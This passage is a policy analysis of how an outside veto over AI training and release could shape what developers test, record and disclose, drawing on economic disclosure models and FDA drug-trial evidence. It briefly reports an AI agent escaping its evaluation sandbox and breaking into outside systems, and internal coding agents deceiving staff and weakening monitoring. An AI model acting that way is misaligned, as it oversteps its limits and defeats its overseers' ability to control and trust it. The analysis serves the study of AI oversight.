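# How an External Veto Could Change What AI Developers Test, Record and Disclose

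## What an external veto is and why the reviewer depends on the developer

An external veto is the power of an outside body to stop or delay an AI developer's training run, internal use of a model or public release until that body is satisfied. The holder could be a government agency, a court or a private organisation with a government licence. The idea became central to US policy in 2026, after the developer Anthropic held back its model Mythos because of the cybersecurity risks. A reviewer, the outside body or person who examines the developer's evidence, rarely starts with much evidence of its own, because the developer trains the model, picks the tests, runs most of them and keeps the records. Under a veto, a worrying test result could stop the launch, where otherwise it would lead to an argument inside the company about what to do.

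Much of what is called oversight is weaker than this. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 for early access to unreleased models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, according to Lau and Frame's *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI's findings are advice that a company can ignore. METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced models can do, also tests some models before release and publishes its results. Publication may embarrass a developer or warn its customers, but the launch can still go ahead. Fines come later still. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that two members of the House of Representatives released in June 2026, would have exposed the largest developers to penalties of up to $1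 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company can decide that a launch is worth a fine, but under a working veto it can't launch until the reviewer agrees.

Vetoes also differ in their default rule for when evidence is missing. If the developer needs the reviewer's consent to proceed, missing evidence delays the launch, so the developer has a reason to supply it. If the developer may proceed unless the reviewer objects, missing evidence helps the developer, because the reviewer has to find grounds for objecting.

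The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had the stricter rule in mind in May 2026 when he spoke of releasing models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Politico, *Why AI vetting is freaking people out*). The comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration fits the order of events, since the company tests first and sells afterwards, but it fits the tests themselves less well. Drug companies run their trials under the agency's framework, and Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that AI has no equivalent. A drug also has a stated use, whereas people use general-purpose models in ways that nobody tested in the laboratory.

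### How a developer reaches a release decision

The large developers set out their release procedures in their own safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The procedures follow a broadly similar sequence, but the companies can rewrite these documents when they like. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold models back until safeguards were adequate, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*.

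The developer's staff begin with capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous. They might ask it to find the errors in a laboratory protocol or to plan the production of a pathogen. The score depends on which version of the model they tested, whether they had disabled its refusals, how many attempts and which tools they allowed it, and how long they spent looking for prompts that bring out the ability. A model that fails on one attempt without a search tool may succeed if it has the tool and ten attempts. A reviewer who receives only the score cannot tell these cases apart. If a test is missing from the file, the reviewer also cannot tell whether the developer skipped it or ran it and left it out.

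An accident in July 2026 suggests how much information about testing stays inside the developer. During an evaluation, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and broke into several outside systems, including those of the software platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it was responsible and had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. Although Hugging Face's own systems had been breached, it still needed OpenAI to explain the test. No release decision depended on that disclosure, and a reviewer with the right to demand records would be better placed than Hugging Face was, but would still need to know which records to ask for.

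After the tests, staff compare the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Some results are clear, but borderline ones neither show that the model has crossed the threshold nor rule it out. Suppose the model helps trained biologists plan faster, but a small trial with novices finds no clear benefit. One reader could call that a pass and another a warning, and the developer decides which interpretation to record. The developer also knows which staff disagreed and whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the scores.

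If the developer concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, or cannot rule it out, it adds safeguards. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that catch requests the model fails to refuse, limits on who gets access, and protection against theft of the model. Testers then look for ways to get around the safeguards, called jailbreaks. The developer holds the list of jailbreaks its testers found, including how much effort each took and whether it has been fixed. Outsiders can look for jailbreaks once the model is public, but they need the developer's permission to do so before release.

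The findings go into a written case. For a single model this is usually a system card, a public document on its abilities and risks. Some developers also produce a risk report, a periodic written assessment of the risks from their models and of their reasons for proceeding. Someone then has to sign off. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The written case gives the reasons the company is willing to state formally, but it need not mention a launch date already promised to customers or a warning that a manager overruled. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.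 This is press reporting of internal complaints and may be one-sided, but it describes the kind of fact that a system card leaves out.

Companies often begin using a model internally before any public release, a practice called internal deployment, and outsiders learn what happens there mainly when the company tells them. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working on internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and had taken steps to weaken the company's monitoring (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this. A reviewer who could veto only releases would have had no obvious occasion to ask about the agents' behavior.

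The reviewer could run some of its own tests, but it would still need the developer's help. Hatheway observes that most of the researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them, and that even METR relies on developers for pre-release access and computing credits. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. This would narrow the gap in access, but the evaluators would still be working as the developer's guests.

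### Four responses that a veto might provoke

A developer that expects a veto has a motive to change what the reviewer sees. The four most worrying responses each occur at a different stage of the process.

1. The developer tests less. If a high score could stop a launch, the company may skip the test, or run it with few attempts and no tools. This is a form of strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would be costly.
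2. The developer records less. Staff run the test and understand the result, but they discuss it aloud and write down little, so that the reviewer later finds a bare score and no trace of the doubts.
3. The developer presents close results favourably. The data exist and so do the notes, and the report to the reviewer picks whichever defensible reading keeps the model below the threshold.
4. The developer takes the decision before review begins. By the time the file arrives, the company has trained the model, put its own engineers to work with it and given customers a date. A refusal now costs far more than it would have six months earlier, and the reviewer knows that.

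None of these responses requires anyone to lie. A lawyer who advises engineers to keep speculation out of their messages is giving ordinary advice, and a manager who puts off an expensive evaluation until the next model may be short of staff. This makes the responses hard to forbid or detect.

These effects remain predictions, because no developer has yet had to win an outside body's consent for release after release. Most of the evidence comes from drug companies, auditors and banks. Other incentives also work against the predicted changes. Developers already test because they want to know what they have built and because big customers ask about safety, and a rule that blocked launches without evidence would give them another reason.

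### Who can block a model as of December 2026

The European Commission holds the clearest standing power. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows it to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began to apply on 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents under Article 91 and run its own evaluations under Article 92, with access that may extend to source code. However, a provider does not need the Commission's consent to launch and may proceed until the Commission objects. Because the remedy concerns the EU market, it is much more certain to cover a release there than a training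 run or a model that only the company's own staff use.

The United States tests models but has no confirmed general power to block them. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Submission is voluntary, and the order directs agencies to develop a classified process for the benchmarks. By late July, the White House had sent draft standards to the developers but had not published them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for their release.

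Yet that June the government did in effect block two models, using export controls, which were meant for something else. Lau and colleagues describe the episode in their June review. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted the Treasury Secretary to a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify pulling the models from everyone. The administration then imposed the export controls, and because Anthropic could not screen out foreign users in real time, it took both models offline worldwide. White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get round the guardrails, which security experts thought might be impossible to give. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let roughly 100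 vetted US organisations regain access to Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls but reserved the right to reconsider. That same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations at the White House's request.

Lau and colleagues also quote Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's own AI Action Plan, who complained that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Anthropic could not have planned for this veto, so the episode reveals fairly little about how a developer would behave under a regular one. It shows that a single jailbreak can lead to a block, and that the two sides may then argue over the jailbreak's severity with no agreed scale. Anthropic has since begun work on such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

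The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, gives no outsider a veto. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary text. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports, so the final decision stays with each company's own directors. Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and acknowledged that it is not legally enforceable.

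State laws have so far focused mainly on audits and disclosure. In September California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which sets up one for registering AI auditors. (AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says SB 813 failed this session, but Lau and colleagues link to the governor's announcement of the signing.) Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Creating a profession of auditors falls well short of giving any of them a veto. Florida is seeking something much closer to a veto. It wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, a restriction that would cover training as well as release.

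The most detailed of the AI bills before Congress, none of which has passed, is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require model documentation, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with more duties for larger developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) adds that the auditors would be independent verification organisations. Neither account mentions any need for approval before release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it in November and might go ahead without her Republican partner. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, will have to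 be reintroduced.

Two other drafts do contain a blocking power. Stan (2026), citing Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. No text was public, and the extent of the power was still under discussion. Anthropic's own draft, which leaked in October, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model only if the model created a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. To prove imminent danger in court, the government would need strong evidence, most of which the developer would hold, so a developer that kept few records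 would be harder to block. The draft does require registered outside evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours, but they can report only what their access lets them find.

### Whether anyone should hold the power

In June 2026 Amodei argued for binding approval, proposing mandatory third-party testing and government power to block high-risk deployments in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that improves itself. Lau and colleagues report that AI safety advocates criticized his company's October draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act and at odds with Anthropic's safety-first reputation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law, and Anthropic replied that it would reconsider the risk thresholds. Hatheway argues that reviews need consequences,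 because a review that cannot change the outcome is not meaningful oversight. In Just Security, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board recommends an outside body with binding authority, modeled on that board, whose rulings on individual cases bind the company. The board is a weaker precedent than it appears, because it can read for itself the posts it rules on.

Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would rather bring the government in early as an adviser. She told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release do nothing about those risks, she said, and they lengthen the period in which only the company can examine the model. She also thought it would have been better for the federal cybersecurity agency to have had early access to Mythos and to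 have been helping critical infrastructure operators prepare.

Opponents of government gatekeeping have a different objection. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Politico that American technology law has mostly punished harm after the fact, and he suggested that requiring approval in advance could conflict with the constitutional rule against prior restraint of speech. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expects approval to create a false sense of security, because a laboratory can reproduce few of the settings in which people will use a general-purpose model. He supports voluntary testing, though, arguing that the government knows things about foreign adversaries that companies do not.

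Toner's objection applies most strongly to a veto that covers only release. A veto that also covered training and internal use would answer part of the objection, but the reviewer would then need to know about unannounced models and would depend on the company to reveal that they exist.

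## How to work out whether a veto makes a developer test less

Whether a veto leads a developer to test less depends largely on what the reviewer concludes when a result is missing and how much a bad result would hurt the developer. Economists have modelled both factors since the early 1980s, usually with sellers and buyers in place of developers and reviewers. Their models show the direction of the incentives, but not how strong they are at an AI company.

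### What a reviewer can conclude from silence

In the simplest models, a firm gains nothing by hiding bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with boxes of apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples in each box. The seller may put as little as he likes on the label, but he cannot lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word. Buyers should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by printing "at least three". Likewise, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even when it is low. Economists call this unraveling.

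If a reviewer knows that a developer has finished a biological-weapons evaluation but finds no result in the file, the reviewer should assume the worst. A developer that foresees this will send in even a poor result. If this worked on AI developers, a reviewer would hardly need a right to demand results.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a "persuasion game" in which an interested party, such as a firm reporting to its regulator, holds several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one, but cannot falsify any. If the regulator can detect that something is missing, its best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the firm's best reply is to disclose everything. That condition is hard to meet, because a reviewer who receives forty evaluation results has to know whether the developer ran forty evaluations or forty-three.

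The argument also fails when the firm may not know its product's quality. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) is the classic treatment of this case, and *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) illustrates it with a seller who tests his product. The test usually reveals the product's quality but is occasionally inconclusive. The seller reports high quality and keeps quiet about low quality. Buyers can't distinguish a seller who is hiding low quality from one whose test was inconclusive, so they think better of the low-quality product than it deserves.

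Suppose that 20 of 100 developers have a dangerous model, and that half of the developers with dangerous models and half of those with safe ones have tested. The 40 who tested and found no danger announce it. The 10 who found a danger stay silent, as do the 50 who never tested, 10 of whom also have dangerous models. That leaves 60 silent developers, 20 of them with dangerous models, so a reviewer who hears nothing from a developer should put the chance of danger at one in three. If 90 per cent of each group had tested, only 28 developers would be silent and the chance would be 71 per cent. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of danger when fewer developers test. In the first case, a reviewer who blocked every silent developer would stop 40 safe models along with the 20 dangerous ones.

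Knowing that a test took place is not enough to restore the unraveling argument. Hummel and colleagues point out that if a test can be inconclusive, an outsider who watched it still does not know what the firm learned. Capability evaluations are often inconclusive. The same paper opens with the example of Alberto Gonzales, then US Attorney General, who said 64 times in four hours at a 2007 Senate hearing that he could not recall. Senators from his own party found this hard to believe because he was known for his memory, but they had no way to show what he remembered.

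Real reviewers may also be less skeptical than the models assume. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which one player, the researcher, could manipulate the selection of a sample to win the approval of another, the evaluator. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the selection. This was a game with assigned roles, so it is weak evidence about experienced professional reviewers. Still, it is a reason not to design a veto that relies on the reviewer drawing every correct inference from a gap in the file.

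### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

A duty to disclose every result is the obvious remedy, but a firm will take that duty into account when it decides whether to test at all. If the authorities can enforce the duty, a firm that discloses nothing cannot have tested.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish good results and sell on better terms, or withhold bad results and pass for an average silent firm, so testing has a limited downside. Under a duty to disclose, the firm has to publish bad results too, which makes testing less valuable, so fewer firms test.

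The duty to disclose also reduces the sales a firm loses by not testing. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect every silent firm of hiding something, so even firms that never tested lose sales. Under a mandate, buyers take silence as proof that the firm does not know, and they treat its product as an ordinary risk. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), which assumes that testing costs nothing, concludes that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

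How much testing falls depends on the economic model. In Polinsky and Shavell's, a firm that must publish its test results still gains on average from a free test, because it can adjust its price to what it learns. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm's gain is half the gain to society. The duty to publish therefore discourages expensive tests, but no firm in the model would refuse a free one. A veto is harsher than a fall in demand, because a seller with bad news can still sell at a lower price, while a vetoed developer cannot launch at all.

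Polinsky and Shavell leave open which rule is better for society. They argue that more firms test under voluntary disclosure, so more good news reaches buyers who would otherwise have stayed away. That advantage matters less for a veto over dangerous models, because the reviewer mainly needs the bad news. They also say the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate what firms test, because it could then require firms to run the tests and disclose the results. In practice such rules are narrow. US law requires bicycle makers to test brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. If a regulator could write only rules of this kind for AI, developers would still choose most of their tests.

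Testing less is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, separates information that makes something more valuable from foreknowledge that only helps one side get a better bargain. He finds that people collect too much information when they are free to keep quiet about it, and he favours mandatory disclosure for sellers. A capability evaluation can be useful to society because somebody can act on the result before release, so less of that kind of testing is a loss.

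### How approval changes the amount of research

A developer that needs approval also has to decide how long to keep gathering evidence. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research bit by bit to persuade an evaluator, with drug approval as the main application. The firm wants approval whether or not the product is good, but it can't hide results because each one becomes public as it arrives. The firm applies once the evidence is favourable enough to win approval. If the early evidence is poor, it gives up when further research is no longer likely to repay its cost.

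A rational evaluator will approve a product only if the evidence makes approval at least as attractive as rejection. If a bad product would do four times as much harm as a good one does good, the product must have at least an 80 per cent chance of being good. An evaluator who can send the firm back for more research will demand a higher probability, because the evaluator benefits from the extra research and the firm pays for it. The firm expects this and abandons doubtful products sooner. Henry and Ottaviani show that the evaluator does better by committing in advance to a lower standard than it would otherwise insist on, because the firm then keeps researching for longer. The firm is better off too. The shifting and secret requirements that Dean Ball complained of in June 2026 resemble the case in which the evaluator makes no commitment.

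Their comparison with a weaker evaluator is less favorable to a veto. The weakest evaluator receives a single request from the firm and must decide on the evidence offered. If research were free and delay harmless, this evaluator would approve too many bad products, while one with a standard fixed in advance would make no mistakes. When research is costly enough or delay harmful enough, the weaker evaluator tends to do better, because a strong one causes firms to drop good products. Which does better depends on how the harm from a bad approval compares with the cost of research and the harm from delay, and that comparison might be very different for the worst AI risks than for most drugs.

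A strict reviewer may also hear less from the developer before any formal application. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a chief executive whose board both advises him and can overrule him. He learns something about a possible project and decides whether to tell the board. A better-informed board gives better advice, but it can also more easily impose its own project. If the board is too independent, he shares nothing, so shareholders may do better with a friendlier board, or with separate bodies for advice and supervision.

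Adams and Ferreira assume that the chief executive gets his information without effort or expense, so their result is about whether he shares what he knows, not whether he decides to find out. The result also depends on the executive wanting the board's advice. An AI developer might want a government laboratory's help with classified biological or cyber risks, as Helen Toner assumes when she argues for the government as an early adviser, and would risk losing that help by staying away. If the reviewer has nothing useful to offer, the developer loses little by keeping quiet.

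### One launch, with and without a veto

The numbers below are illustrative and show how these incentives combine when a bad result can stop a launch. The units are arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the launch to the developer | 100 |
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.2 |
| L | Loss the developer itself bears if it releases a dangerous model | 50 |
| F | Cost of fixing a danger voluntarily | 30 |
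| C | Cost to the developer when the reviewer vetoes a dangerous model | 60 |
| t | Cost of a test | 2 |

A veto is worse for the developer than a voluntary fix because the developer must not only make the fix but also accept a delay and convince the reviewer. The developer must disclose whatever it finds. The reviewer vetoes every model that a test shows to be dangerous, and the model is safe by the time the veto ends. We assume at first that the test finds every danger and never raises a false alarm.

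Without a veto, a developer that releases an untested model can expect 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 90. Testing costs 2 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a danger, which the developer will fix for 30 because releasing the model unfixed would cost 50. A developer that tests can therefore expect 100 − 2 − 0.2 × 30 = 92, so it tests and releases no dangerous models.

If a veto is added with a default rule that lets untested models through, the developer still earns 90 by not testing. A bad result now loses it 60, so it earns 100 − 2 − 0.2 × 60 = 86 by testing. The developer therefore stops testing, and 20 per cent of its releases are dangerous. This leaves both sides worse off, because the developer earns 90 instead of 92 and the public is exposed to dangers that the developer would have fixed without the veto.

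In symbols, testing pays V − t − pC and not testing pays V − pL. Under this default rule, the developer tests only if

p(L − C) > t.

Here the left side is 0.2 × (50 − 60) = −2, which is below the test's cost of 2. Whenever L is smaller than C, the left side is negative, so the developer will not test however likely the danger is. It would refuse even a free test, because with t at zero its payoff would be 88 if it tested and 90 if it did not. Refusing a free test saves no money, so this is strategic ignorance in the strict sense. A decision-maker acting alone never loses from free information because it can always ignore it, but the developer loses here because the reviewer would act on the result.

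Without a veto, the same steps give the condition p(L − F) > t, as long as a fix costs less than the loss it prevents. With these numbers, a developer tests if L is above 40 without the veto, or above 70 with it. The veto therefore stops testing only by developers whose L is between 40 and 70. The gap of 30 is the difference between the cost of a veto and the cost of a voluntary fix.

Suppose instead that the reviewer refuses any untested model, as drug regulators refuse untested drugs. The developer now earns nothing unless it tests, so it tests and expects to earn 86. But if it may choose the test, it will look for one that finds fewer dangers. Suppose another test also costs 2 but catches only half of the dangers. There is a 10 per cent chance that it finds a danger and the veto costs the developer 60, and a 10 per cent chance that it misses one and the developer bears the loss of 50.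 With the weaker test, the developer expects to earn 100 − 2 − 0.1 × 60 − 0.1 × 50 = 87, which is one more than with the full test, and 10 per cent of releases are dangerous.

More generally, a test that catches a share s of the dangers pays

V − t − pL + sp(L − C).

If L is below C, this falls as s rises. If the tests cost the same, the developer therefore prefers the weakest one that the reviewer will accept. The developer's payoff from a test that caught nothing would be 88. Without a veto, the developer prefers the stronger test because finding a danger saves it money. Its payoff is then 92 with the full test and 90 with the half test.

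In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) reach a related result for sellers who choose their own tests and decide which results to publish. They expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate such markets and find that a planner could improve outcomes by raising the certification standard. Their sellers want to persuade buyers who know little about the product, whereas the developer here wants to avoid a veto. In both cases, the other side learns less than it could because the tested party designs the test.

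### When the developer bears little of the harm

The example so far has assumed that the developer loses enough from a dangerous release to fix the problem unasked. Suppose L is only 20, because other people bear more of the damage. Without a veto, the developer would not spend 30 on a fix to avoid a loss of 20. It would release the model whatever a test showed, so testing would waste money. The developer earns 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 96 on average if it releases untested and 94 if it tests, so it neither tests nor fixes, and 20 per cent of its releases are dangerous.

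The developer carries on as before if the veto lets untested models through, but has to test if the veto blocks them by default. It still prefers the half test, which is worth 100 − 2 − 0.1 × 60 − 0.1 × 20 = 90, to the full test, which is worth 86. Even so, dangerous releases fall from 20 to 10 per cent.

| Rule | If L is 50: choice and payoff | Dangerous releases | If L is 20: choice and payoff | Dangerous releases |
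|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | Full test and fix, 92 | 0% | No test and no fix, 96 | 20% |
| Veto, but untested models may launch | No test, 90 | 20% | No test, 96 | 20% |
| Veto, untested models may not launch, reviewer accepts the half test | Half test, 87 | 10% | Half test, 90 | 10% |

When the default is refusal, the same veto raises dangerous releases from zero to 10 per cent for one developer and halves them for the other. A veto that lets untested models through doesn't reduce dangerous releases in either column. The European Commission's power is closer to this kind of veto than to one that refuses by default, although the example leaves out the Commission's right to run its own evaluations.

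When L is 20, the veto costs the developer 6 per launch and halves the danger, preventing a dangerous release in one launch in ten. Leaving aside the reviewer's own costs, this is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than 60 of harm to people outside the company. A reviewer who accepted only the full test would eliminate dangerous releases in both columns, and the developer would still launch, since 86 is better than nothing. But the developer would drop a launch worth less than 14, because it would not cover the costs of testing and a possible veto. This is a simple example of the abandoned products in Henry and Ottaviani's model.

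### Which assumptions carry the result

The comparison between L and C matters most. C is what the developer expects to lose when a reviewer acts on a bad result, including delay. L is the developer's average loss across all the ways a dangerous release might turn out. A model that could help to make a biological weapon might never be used for one, and if it were, the developer could lose no more than it owns. L can therefore be small even where the possible harm to others is enormous. Polinsky and Shavell find that strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm however careful it was, makes disclosure rules irrelevant to buyers, because the firm will compensate them. That finding cannot apply to harm greater than the firm can pay for.

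The result with L at 50 also depends on an enforceable duty to disclose. If the developer could test in secret, it would find the danger, fix it for 30, release a safe model and be back at 92. With L at 20, secrecy would help it find a test that its dangerous model could pass. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes use subpoenas and testimony under oath to discover what a firm knows. An AI reviewer without comparable powers cannot count on the duty having either effect.

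It is also unrealistic to assume that tests are perfect. Suppose that 5 per cent of safe models fail the full test by mistake, and that each false alarm costs as much as a correct one. With L at 50 and no veto, the developer's payoff from testing is then 90.8, still slightly more than from not testing. With a veto, the payoff from testing is 83.6. Each false alarm costs the developer 60 with a veto and 30 without one, so an honest developer has an additional reason to avoid a noisy test under a veto.

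The example gives every developer the same 20 per cent chance of danger, but real developers have hunches from earlier models. Under the lenient default, with L at 80, a developer would test only if it put the chance of danger above 10 per cent. A developer confident that its model was safe would therefore skip the test, even though the loss exceeded the cost of a veto. Prior knowledge also complicates the case for mandatory disclosure. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that a duty to disclose produces the best possible outcome when buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not when sellers already know something before they investigate.

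Finally, the calculation assumes that the launch is worth 100 whether or not anyone has tested the model. If customers would pay 5 less for an untested model, then with L at 50, not testing would be worth 85 to the developer under the lenient veto, and it would test after all. It is uncertain whether large customers would pay less for a model that lacked one particular evaluation, and they would first have to know it was missing.

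## Deciding what to test: evidence from drug regulation

US drug law applies the stricter default rule. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the FDA won't approve it without trials. In the numerical example, this kind of rule made the developer test, but it still looked for the weakest test the reviewer would accept. The FDA has a good solution to that problem for tests of whether a drug works, but it has had more trouble with tests of whether a drug does harm. Capability evaluations are more like the tests for harm.

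### What the FDA knows before a trial begins

Drug companies test a drug's safety and effect in a small group of patients (phase II), then its effect in a larger group (phase III). The FDA gives phase III trials the most weight. Before a trial starts, the company sends the agency a protocol that sets out who will take part, what dose they will get and which measurement will count as the main result (the primary outcome). When the company applies for approval, it must report the results of all its phase II and phase III trials, including the failures. It also supplies data on individual patients, so the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis.

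Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, point out that a company cannot hide a trial or switch its outcome if the FDA had the protocol before the trial began. A company that measures ten outcomes has a fair chance of a good result on one of them by luck, but the protocol specifies in advance which one counts. The regulator in Milgrom's persuasion game could rely on extreme skepticism only if it could tell that something was missing. The FDA can check for missing results by comparing what a company submits with the protocols.

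### The same trials in the FDA's files and in the journals

Medical journals long had no such list, and companies could choose which trials to send them. Researchers could therefore compare what the same companies told the FDA and the journals about the same trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and others, 2008) did this for 12 antidepressants, using FDA reviews of trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA's analysis found 51 per cent of the trials positive, while 94 per cent of those published in journals appeared positive, according to American Medical News (2008).

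Part of the gap came from unpublished trials. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, 23 of the 74 trials never appeared in print, and the unpublished share ranged from zero for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67 per cent for bupropion. Because the share varied, a doctor could not have corrected for it by marking every drug down by the same amount. The rest of the gap came from articles that drew a more positive conclusion than the FDA had, for instance by opening with a favourable result that was not the primary outcome.

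The 2022 paper repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. It counted a trial as openly reported if a journal article reached the same conclusion as the FDA. Effect size here means the average difference between drug and placebo, divided by the spread of patients' scores.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
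| Trials that the FDA did not judge positive | 37 | 15 |
| Of these, openly reported in journals | 4 (11%) | 7 (47%) |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Reporting in journals improved, but more than half of the newer unfavourable trials were still either left unpublished or published in a way that changed their meaning. Turner and colleagues think new rules on public trial registration played a major part in the improvement, though they allow that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway. The newer figures cover only four drugs, and the gap in effect size disappears if the analysis includes only the doses that the FDA clearly approved.

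The maker of desvenlafaxine, one of the newer drugs, had two trials that found no significant benefit. It published both in one article, which used a different statistical method for patients who dropped out, and the combined result was significant. Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using the method in the FDA's files and got an effect size of 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. The article did report the trials' separate results, starting on the fifth page of its results section.

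The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, two positive and five negative. The negative trials enrolled 2,050 patients in total, and none was published in a journal. Journal readers therefore saw two successes in two trials, while the FDA saw two in seven. If a drug does nothing and each trial has a 2.5 per cent chance of favouring it by luck, two out of two trials will favour it about once in 1,600 cases, but at least two out of seven will do so about once in 80. The FDA still approved vilazodone, and the full set of trials does show a benefit, though a smaller one than the published trials do (an effect size of 0.16 rather than 0.28). A complete file lets a reviewer judge the evidence properly, but it doesn't require the reviewer to be strict.

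These comparisons are good evidence that a gate with advance protocols makes companies submit results they would rather not show. They are weaker evidence that the gate makes companies run the trials, because Turner and colleagues treat the FDA's files as the full set, and those files don't include trials that companies decided not to run. Companies would probably have run some trials anyway to persuade doctors. But doctors were basing prescriptions on a flattering selection of results, so a company would have had little reason to pay for seven trials if two were enough to persuade them.

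### What companies do near the pass mark

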